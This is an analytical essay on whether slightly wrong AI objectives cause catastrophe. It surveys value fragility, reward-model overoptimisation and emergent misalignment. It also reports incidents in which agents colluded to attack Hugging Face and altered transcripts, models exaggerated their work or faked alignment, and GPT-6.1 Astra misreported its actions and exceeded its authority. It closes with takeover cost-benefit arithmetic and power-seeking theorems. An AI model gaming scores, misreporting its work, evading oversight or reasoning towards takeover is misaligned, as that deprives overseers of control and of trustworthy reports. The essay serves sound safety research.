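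Rohin Shah argued that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar, and predicted that systems with rich enough data would acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. He also argued that nobody would be able to check whether a system had learned the right concepts, and compared relying on such a system to building the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones without running any simulations. Shah answered that he was predicting what would probably happen, not guaranteeing it. Both may be right, because learned values could be likely to end up close to human values even if nobody could verify this in advance.

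### Disagreement between people

Carlsmith separates value fragility from the question of whether people would come to agree if they reflected on their values. Suppose Ana and Ben have almost the same values, but Ana cares slightly more about privacy. Ana has reason to think Ben's ideal future would be nearly worthless only if value is fragile and their differences would survive reflection. If reflection would make their values identical, strong optimisation would have no difference to magnify. Without fragility, each would like the other's ideal future even if small differences remained.

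The same reasoning applies if we replace Ben with an AI system. Its values might start close to Ana's and move away as it resolved conflicts among its own values. Nate Soares of MIRI expects the first AI minds to be tangles of makeshift parts whose final behaviour depends on exactly how they resolve such conflicts. But Carlsmith points out that this is also a fair description of human minds.

He uses this to test the fragility argument. The version based on Goodhart's law applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, so if it is sound, it also applies to differences between people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Many of them think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but under extreme optimisation one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would empty it. Classical utilitarians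 might also disagree about the best kind of pleasure. The argument also applies to a person and their future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. But anyone who rejects the conclusion needs to explain what limits fragility between people, and ask whether it would also limit fragility between people and AI systems.

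One possible explanation is that people have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings. Carlsmith replies that nobody has shown these similarities are enough. If they are, an AI system that learned from human writing and judgements might share some of what matters, though it would not have a human body or genes.

Jenner and Treutlein suggest another explanation, that differences between people are usually of a harmless kind. Presumably everyone would object to the tampered sensors if they knew about them. This is a better answer because it identifies which differences are dangerous instead of relying on general similarity. But it doesn't cover the two kinds of utilitarian, who could agree on all the facts and still want opposite futures, or a complete egoist, who could understand everyone else's wishes perfectly and give them no weight.

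If value is fragile between people, that also affects Grace's argument about the human region. An AI system with human-like values may still be no worse than a randomly chosen person, but you might expect a future shaped by either to contain very little that you value. The comparison is comforting only if most people's ideal futures are good by your standards.

### Do values add up or multiply?

The harm from an error also depends on how the things people value combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. A world of happy and free people who are all clones might fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so might a world of very diverse people engineered to be happy drones.

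Suppose there are ten dimensions of value, each scored from 0 to 1. The table compares the average of the scores with their product.

| Scores on the ten dimensions | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

If total value is the product of the scores on each dimension, Yudkowsky is right about losing a single value, since a zero on one dimension makes the total zero. Grace is right that we can conclude little from this about smaller errors, because a 10% loss on one dimension reduces the total by only 10%. But small losses on many dimensions compound quickly. With 100 dimensions at 0.99 each, the product is about 0.37.

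Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which each dimension gets a random score between 0 and 1. Their figures fit five dimensions whose scores are multiplied together. The average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in 1,000 is worth more than 0.48. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best future humanity could realistically achieve. If that best future is worth 0.48, about 1.5% of futures are mostly great. If we average the five scores instead and set the standard in the same way, about 69% are.

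However, training does not select values at random. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. The model shows how small the range of acceptable values may be, but it can't be used to estimate how often developers will miss that range, because they are aiming for it.

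A system that actively divides resources can do better or worse than the table suggests. Suppose it has ten units to divide among the ten dimensions, and the value to people is the product of the amounts. Equal shares give a value of 1. If the system also multiplies the amounts, but gives five dimensions 10% too much weight and the other five 10% too little, it allocates 1.1 units to each of the first five and 0.9 to each of the rest. The product is about 0.95, so people lose only about 5% of the value.

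Now suppose the system gives the ten dimensions almost equal weights but adds the amounts instead of multiplying them. It gets the highest score by putting all ten units into the dimension with the most weight. By people's standards, the result is worth nothing. Tests on familiar cases might miss this error, because when every dimension is near 1, a small change to any of them has almost the same effect on the sum as on the product.

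This is one possible answer to Grace, who asked for a slight difference that would be catastrophic. She could reply that the training data would reveal this difference, because history and fiction are full of prosperous people who lack freedom or friends, and readers don't think the rest of their prosperity makes up for it. It is harder to judge whether a system would learn to combine values as people do than whether it would learn to recognise each one.

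Moorhouse and MacAskill find some support in individual lives for the idea that values multiply. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the middle of the population than to the top. This counts against a simple average, but it doesn't clearly support a pure product either, because such a life is still worth something. Values might multiply to some extent even if no single one can reduce the total to zero.

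They also distinguish "fussy" moral views, on which very few futures are mostly great, from "easygoing" ones, on which many are. On one fussy view, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. There may be 20 billion galaxies within reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. By this standard, an AI system that harmed nobody but stayed in one galaxy would leave almost all of that value unrealised.

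Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy, but acknowledge that a future far below the best could still be wonderful. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people living in peace on or beyond a restored Earth, and argue that even this could miss most of the available value. If so, it would be a catastrophe only in the sense of lost value, like Bostrom's false utopia.

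### What evidence would decide?

A commenter on Grace's 2019 essay proposed finding the image that a cat detector scores highest and checking whether it looks like a cat. Researchers could run a similar test on human values. They would train a model to predict people's judgements of plans, search harder and harder for the plans it scores highest, and ask people who knew all the facts to judge the results. The test would support Grace if the plans kept improving or levelled off as the search intensified, and Jenner and Treutlein if the plans got worse. Experiments on reward models have already found that true quality can fall under strong optimisation, so the important question is whether better-trained models stay accurate under a harder search. The test would also have to use plans whose real effects the judges could discover independently, because otherwise a plan that only looked good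 would count as a success.

Carlsmith suggests that comparing people's values with each other could also provide evidence. If strong optimisation doesn't drive those values far apart, this may give clues about how far it would drive human values from those of different kinds of AI system. Researchers could ask people with different moral views to design ideal societies, discuss them at length and then rate each other's designs. High ratings would count against the claim that values are extremely fragile, although judging a society on paper is a much weaker test than judging a universe optimised to the limit.

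Researchers could test whether people's values add up or multiply by using the gambles with which Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value. They could offer people a choice between a guaranteed future that is perfect in nine respects but completely lacks a tenth, and a gamble with a 50% chance of a perfect future and a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who averages the ten respects would value the guaranteed future at 0.9 and the gamble at 0.5, and would take the guarantee. Someone who multiplies them would value the guaranteed future at zero and take the gamble. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people are poor judges of distant futures. We tend to imagine that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then notice how much is still missing once we get it.

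## What do tests and incidents with real AI systems show about small errors?

Since at least 2019, developers have recorded what happened when they gave an AI system a faulty objective, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by mistake. None of these systems was a superintelligence, but the records help show whether the same error does more harm in a more capable system and how quickly people catch such errors.

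### A reversed sign

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training language models on people's ratings of the models' writing, an early form of RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever people would rate lowest. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when it was given an innocent opening to continue.

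A reversed reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty on departures from the original model, and the two changes together left the model fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

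One wrong sign is a tiny error in a program, but it produced nearly the worst possible objective because it ranked outcomes in reverse. The incident is therefore evidence that a small programming error can produce a very wrong objective, not that a slightly wrong objective is disastrous. It also fits Wiener's warning about speed, since the machine had finished before anyone looked, though the only harm was one spoiled training run.

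Another error in the same project did less harm. The team asked raters to mark down inaccurate or repetitive summaries, but forgot to have them mark down copying. After training on 60,000 ratings, one model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when it summarised forum posts, and another did so 98% of the time with news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people. Originality had fallen almost to its minimum, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts for an omitted attribute. But copying also made the summaries more accurate. In a check of 30 forum posts and 30 news articles, the copying models summarised 26 and 29 accurately, while models that had only imitated human summaries did so for 8 and 19.

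### The same error in larger agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a faulty objective does more harm in a more capable system. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each reward, they trained agents of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored each agent on the reward it should have been given.

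As the agents got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell suddenly at a particular size, when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Kind of error | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right things, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different considerations in place of the true ones | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
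| Too narrow an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they agree with the earlier arithmetic, in which wrong weights often did little harm. Wrong weights can still do harm, though. One *Riverraid* proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger agents did no worse with it, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

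The clearest sudden change came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars before the motorway and left the passengers stuck. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. The average is 25 metres per second if the tenth car merges and all ten travel at 25, but 27 if it stays still and the others travel at 30.

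Some of the other failures are open to dispute. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger agents lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more, even after savings on emergency visits. Many patients would prefer the proxy. In the epidemic task, a larger agent kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average by acting early. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward included the political cost of imposing rules before people could see a reason for them.

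In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, even when the agents exploited the difference between them. A developer who checked only for a positive correlation could have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also built three automatic detectors, which compared each agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each detector did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

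These results support the claim that more optimisation can turn a tolerable error into a harmful one with little warning. But the sudden drops occurred between separate agents of different sizes, not in one agent that grew while in use, so a developer can test a larger agent before giving it control of real traffic.

### How far can developers push a reward model?

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards by hand, but in RLHF the faults come from a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as developers optimise harder against such a model.

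Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and used the 6-billion-parameter model to check whether the answers had really improved.

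They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward R follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The original model has a reward of zero. Both α and β depend on the proxy, with α setting the early gain and β setting how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out.

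For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can apply the first formula to specific values of n. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative, not measured.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

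The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then successfully tested it up to 60,000. The last row of the table is far outside that range. Proxies with more parameters or more training data gave better true scores, so a smaller error did less harm. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

A more capable system does not always do more damage with the same faulty reward, contrary to a simple reading of Pan and colleagues. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the proxy's score and the true score hardly changed. But they compared only two sizes in detail.

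Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements are used in place of the true reward. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not fix the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Such a law would help developers decide how far to optimise with the preference data they have.

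In these experiments, too much optimisation made answers worse, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. The results confirm the turning point that the theory of Goodhart effects predicts, but they do not show whether a system beyond that point would harm anyone.

### Do errors spread?

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that, unlike those above, spread beyond the task where it arose. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained unexplained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original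 model gave no harmful answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training.

Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". They saw less of it when they trained a model on secure code, or on the same insecure code after requests that explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. They suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

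The error was small in scope because the training covered a single task, but every example of that task was bad. Other researchers found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, and that a little further training on good examples reduced it noticeably. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike that of Bostrom's machines, and they caution that their questions may not predict practical harm. Even so, developers can't assume that an error in one part of training will affect only that part. They also can't assume that a remedy has worked just because the behaviour no longer appears in ordinary tests. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide the behaviour until a particular context triggers it.

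Training on insecure code was a deliberate choice, but reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what the reward was for, often arises by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also faked agreement with its developers' aims in 50% of responses and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do either. A simple remedy was to give the model instructions during training that removed the link between cheating on the task and misbehaving in general. The model then cheated as often as before, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow in the same way.

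The researchers in Anthropic's study supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so Longterm Wiki's conclusion that such failures can arise from ordinary optimisation, without anyone trying to cause them, is only partly true of this study. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a test that used reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to cheat in some contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. Whether an error spreads seems to depend on details of the training, and nobody can yet predict this reliably.

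### Wrong goals or confusion?

The argument for catastrophe needs a system that pursues its faulty objective consistently. Many failures of current models look more like confusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They usually put each question or task to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

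Error consists of bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even among attempts at the same question, where long and short attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as incoherent as the smaller models' errors, though the trend was noisy. The researchers conclude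 that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This counts against Bostrom's picture of a single-minded machine, but less against the claim about faulty objectives. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their own tasks were essentially right. Where an objective is wrong, they worry that its error would come to dominate as models improve. For example, a model might have a bias of 2, half from a faulty objective and half from its own failure to pursue that objective, and a variance of 6. Its total error, the bias squared plus the variance, is 10, and 60% of it is incoherent. A better model that pursues the same faulty objective with no bias of its own and a variance of 0.25 has a total error of 1.25, of which 20% is incoherent and 80% comes from the objective.

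The measure can also count deliberate behaviour as incoherence. For example, a model might always avoid the right answer to a question with four options and pick at random from the other three. Its aim is consistent, but a third of its squared error is variance.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes behaviour somewhere between confusion and a wrong goal. Its author had been giving long, difficult tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had done, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. On very hard tasks, they commonly cheated without making this clear. Other AI systems that reviewed the work sometimes accepted these claims, even when told to look for that kind of cheating. Yet when the author asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it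 typically admitted that it had not.

The author suspects that training rewarded work that looked finished when graders could not easily check it. If so, the objective went wrong in the way Jenner and Treutlein expected, by tracking what people approve of instead of what they want. But the author doubts that the models have a coherent wrong goal, and thinks they have a jumble of habits that scored well in training.

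The post reports one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks, so it doesn't measure how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The author gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected something similar to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. The author also thinks the underlying problem would eventually cause an existential catastrophe if nobody solved it, a forecast that goes well beyond the behaviour in the post.

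### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did harm outside OpenAI, the company testing them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

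The test's developers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to get a passing score from the automatic scorer anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check.

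A few impossible questions in a human exam would usually only waste the candidates' time. Here, impossible tasks led to an attack on another company, because the agents were skilled, persistent and able to work together. This supports the claim that a small mistake can have much larger effects when a system optimises strongly. But the impossible tasks were only part of the error. Someone who wanted an honest measure of their ability would have reported that a task could not be done. These agents acted as if little mattered except the score. This is far from what OpenAI wanted, and closer to "make us smile" than to a slightly odd concept of honesty.

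The incident also bears on how easily people can correct an error. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. They did this because they thought the scorer would read the transcripts, but people rely on the same records to find out what went wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the discovery that its own agents were probably responsible came on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

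METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it marked any omission important to its conclusions.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. Whether it is depends partly on what caused the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks such investigations should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Nobody can say how large the original error in training was until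 someone answers these questions.

### Errors caught before release

OpenAI caught a later error much sooner. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

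Eight days later, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. This may be the closest real example of an objective with slightly wrong weights. Users want both persistence and restraint, and training that rewards persistence a little too much could produce a model that exceeds its authority. But OpenAI has not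 published the details needed to confirm this. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans to keep the base model and train it further.

More capable models are not necessarily less likely to act without authorisation. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

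### From current systems to superintelligence

Sceptics can point out that people noticed all of these errors and that none came close to a catastrophe. Every learned reward is somewhat wrong, and the usual result is a poor summary or an unfinished task. Most known errors in deployed systems have had limited effects, and developers have corrected them. If any slight error were enough to cause a disaster, we might expect a much worse record by now.

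Defenders reply that we should expect this record if their argument is right, because current systems mostly cannot outpace or resist correction. The record also includes only the errors that people found. The reply is fair, but it means the limited harm so far is hardly evidence for either side. Suppose we initially give the argument a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that a record with no catastrophe had a 99% chance of occurring if the argument is right and a 100% chance if it is wrong. After seeing that record, we should still give the argument a 49.7% chance.

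The worst incident, the attack on Hugging Face, is also the kind of event someone could have predicted whether they expect superintelligence to cause human extinction or merely expect AI agents to be unreliable and too persistent for many years.

Neither side can assume that current trends will continue. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour could change abruptly as its size increased, so good behaviour in today's models does not guarantee good behaviour in later ones. Bad behaviour may not continue either, since developers have a commercial reason to remove it and may train later systems quite differently. Current systems also lack some of the options that matter most to the argument. The agent could not prevent OpenAI from stopping the training run on 20 September, so we learn little from it about what an agent would do if it could prevent a shutdown.

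Evidence about the speed of correction would be more useful. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, but only 15 minutes to detect the agent that had reached the chatbot. These two incidents are too different to show a trend. Response times from more incidents over time, compared with how much an agent could do before anyone noticed, would show whether correction was winning the race that Grace described.

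## Would a wrong objective lead to human extinction?

A system that people could not correct could pursue a faulty objective indefinitely. The future that scores highest under that objective may be worth little to people, but it doesn't follow that anyone dies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take existential risk to mean mainly the risk of human extinction. Yet the usual argument, as they set it out, ends with people losing control of a superintelligent system, which isn't enough by itself to cause extinction.

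| Step | What it needs besides a wrong objective |
|---|---|
| The system can take control | Enough ability and access to overcome people and any AI systems on their side |
| It prefers to take control | Goals that power would serve, and more to gain than to lose |
| It succeeds | A plan that works in practice, despite surprises and resistance |
| It has no reason to spare people | A gain from their deaths, or from taking what they live on, that outweighs any value it places on them |

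If each step had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 41%. The error in the objective mainly affects the second and fourth steps. The other two depend on capability, and a system with a perfect objective might be just as able to take control.

### What a takeover plan requires

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) lists the conditions a system must meet before it could rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must consider plans that lead to world control. It must also care about some result in the world, over a period long enough to seize power and then use it. For example, a system that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from seizing power if doing so takes a month.

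Carlsmith expects developers to build most of these features on purpose, because a good assistant has to carry out long, complicated tasks. He is less sure how far into the future the system's goals will extend. A system trained to make money over the next year needs goals that extend at least a year, but the older arguments often assume goals that extend over the entire future of the universe.

Grace doubts that a useful system has to seize every opportunity to advance its goal. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They forecast demand and plan strategy, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way. Such a system could have a seriously wrong objective and never consider a takeover. Grace does not claim to know whether training will produce systems like this.

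If a system does consider a takeover, Carlsmith thinks its choice depends on five things:

- how much it values the best peaceful alternative
- how much it values the world it would control afterwards
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

Carlsmith also separates three questions that discussions of fragile values tend to merge: what a system would do with the world after taking it over, whether it would have a reason to take over if that were very easy, and whether it would have one if that were hard. Yudkowsky's claim about fragility applies most directly to the first.

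### When taking over is easy

Suppose an AI system is almost certain to succeed at taking over and can choose among many methods. The risk of failure then gives it little reason not to try. A rule against lying or killing may not stop it either, because it can probably find a method that the rule, as the system interprets it, doesn't forbid. Even if a world run by people would give the system 99% of the value it could get, taking over would add the last 1% with almost no downside.

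For this reason Carlsmith thinks fragility is irrelevant to the incentive to take over in the easy case. A system has that incentive if it expects the future to be even slightly better under its own control, even if it thinks a future run by humans would be good. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence with excellent values, like Yudkowsky's hypothetical Sovereign, that might take charge legally and peacefully and then govern very well. The exception is a system that objects to takeovers as such, perhaps because it values fairness and legitimate government.

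This argument requires takeover to be extraordinarily easy. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the week with their family and to make one paperclip. If they ruled the world, they could check repeatedly that the paperclip existed. But conquering the world would mean leaving their family for a month of hacking and construction, so they would do better to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. Conquest would be worthwhile only if they could do it without leaving their family.

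A takeover also has to leave a world worth having. Someone who would happily accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom may not want it if winning it takes a nuclear attack that leaves only radioactive ruins. Matthew Barnett, who had argued that language models weaken part of the older case for AI risk, commented on Carlsmith's essay that violent takeovers have a downside. He gave this as the main reason he worries about them less than many others do.

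### When taking over is hard

If a takeover is difficult, the system has to weigh the risk against what it would get by cooperating, and fragility matters again. Discussions of fragile values usually concern how good a future run by an AI system would be by human values. Carlsmith considers how good a future run by people would be by the system's values. If small differences in values lead to very different ideal futures, then a world that people had optimised to the limit could be as worthless to the system as a world of paperclips is to us. The system would then have a great deal to gain from a takeover, even a risky one.

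Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the system, minus 0.05 for the things it objects to doing on the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and B the value of a world run by people. An attempt with probability p of success is worth making if

0.95p + (1 − p)F > B

The table gives the lowest chance of success that would justify an attempt.

| Value to the system of a world run by people (B) | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −1 |
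|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 53% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.99 | Never justified | Never justified |

The system in the first row, for which a human future is nearly worthless, would attempt a takeover at odds that the system in the third row would refuse. The system in the last row would not attempt one even if success were certain, because the gain would not outweigh its mild objections to the methods. So a system that gets most of its value from a small amount of resources has much less to gain from a takeover, as long as it expects people to let it have those resources.

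People can influence that expectation. Carlsmith suggests that credible promises to share power, or to treat AI systems well, could raise the value of the peaceful alternative. The system's time horizon also matters, since a system that cares only about the next ten years has no reason to mind what people might do with distant galaxies in a million years. If a human-run world remained a mixture of many groups with different aims, it might never be optimised hard enough to look worthless to anyone.

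### Would a system with random goals seek power?

Much of the case for expecting systems to prefer control rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for many of the same means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this claim with decision theory. For the sake of argument, he grants Bostrom that the goals of an undesigned superintelligence are like a random draw from all possible goals. He then asks what Sia, his name for a perfectly rational system with such goals, would choose.

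Gallow thinks Bostrom's definition blurs the difference between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. He could do more if he were a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. To predict what Sia will do, we need to know what Sia would have to give up and risk to gain power, as well as the benefits of having it.

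Gallow proves that in a single choice between two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the options are. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that lead to more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve its present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

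One of Gallow's examples shows the bias towards later choices. Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is a 90% chance that the favourite comes after the first day, so Sia will probably wait. A similar comparison explains the bias towards keeping desires. If Sia keeps its desires, it can choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the one it values most, keeping its desires is best two times out of three.

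But a bias towards more choices is different from a drive to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

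The bias towards keeping desires supports one part of the argument from small errors, since it gives a system a reason to resist correction. Otherwise, Gallow's results weaken Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. They are less relevant to a system with a slightly wrong objective, because its goals are far from random. If training gets those goals nearly right, we need to know what particular mistake remains, and we can't learn that from Bostrom's general thesis or Gallow's criticism of it.

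### Theorems about shutdown

In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues gave the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states a system could reach. If one action leads to more possibilities than another, it is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as the other is. A system that has shut down stays in a single state, so staying on is better in most shuffles. With one shutdown state and four other final states, for example, shutdown gets the highest reward in a fifth of the shuffles.

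In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that a system acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. To show what is wrong with counting shuffles, he replaces the single shutdown state with a region of many states called Dreamland. A system that enters Dreamland can never leave and does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and the other four final states stay the same, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 96% of the shuffles.

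If we trust the count, developers can make most systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sensible system would probably see little difference between one night of counting sheep and another, but then we can't predict much about its behavior from the number of states. The same problem applies to the conclusion about shutdown.

Avoiding shutdown also falls well short of taking over the world, since a system that stays switched on could be preparing either to harm people or to help them. Turner and colleagues conjectured that systems would gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they gave no extended argument for this.

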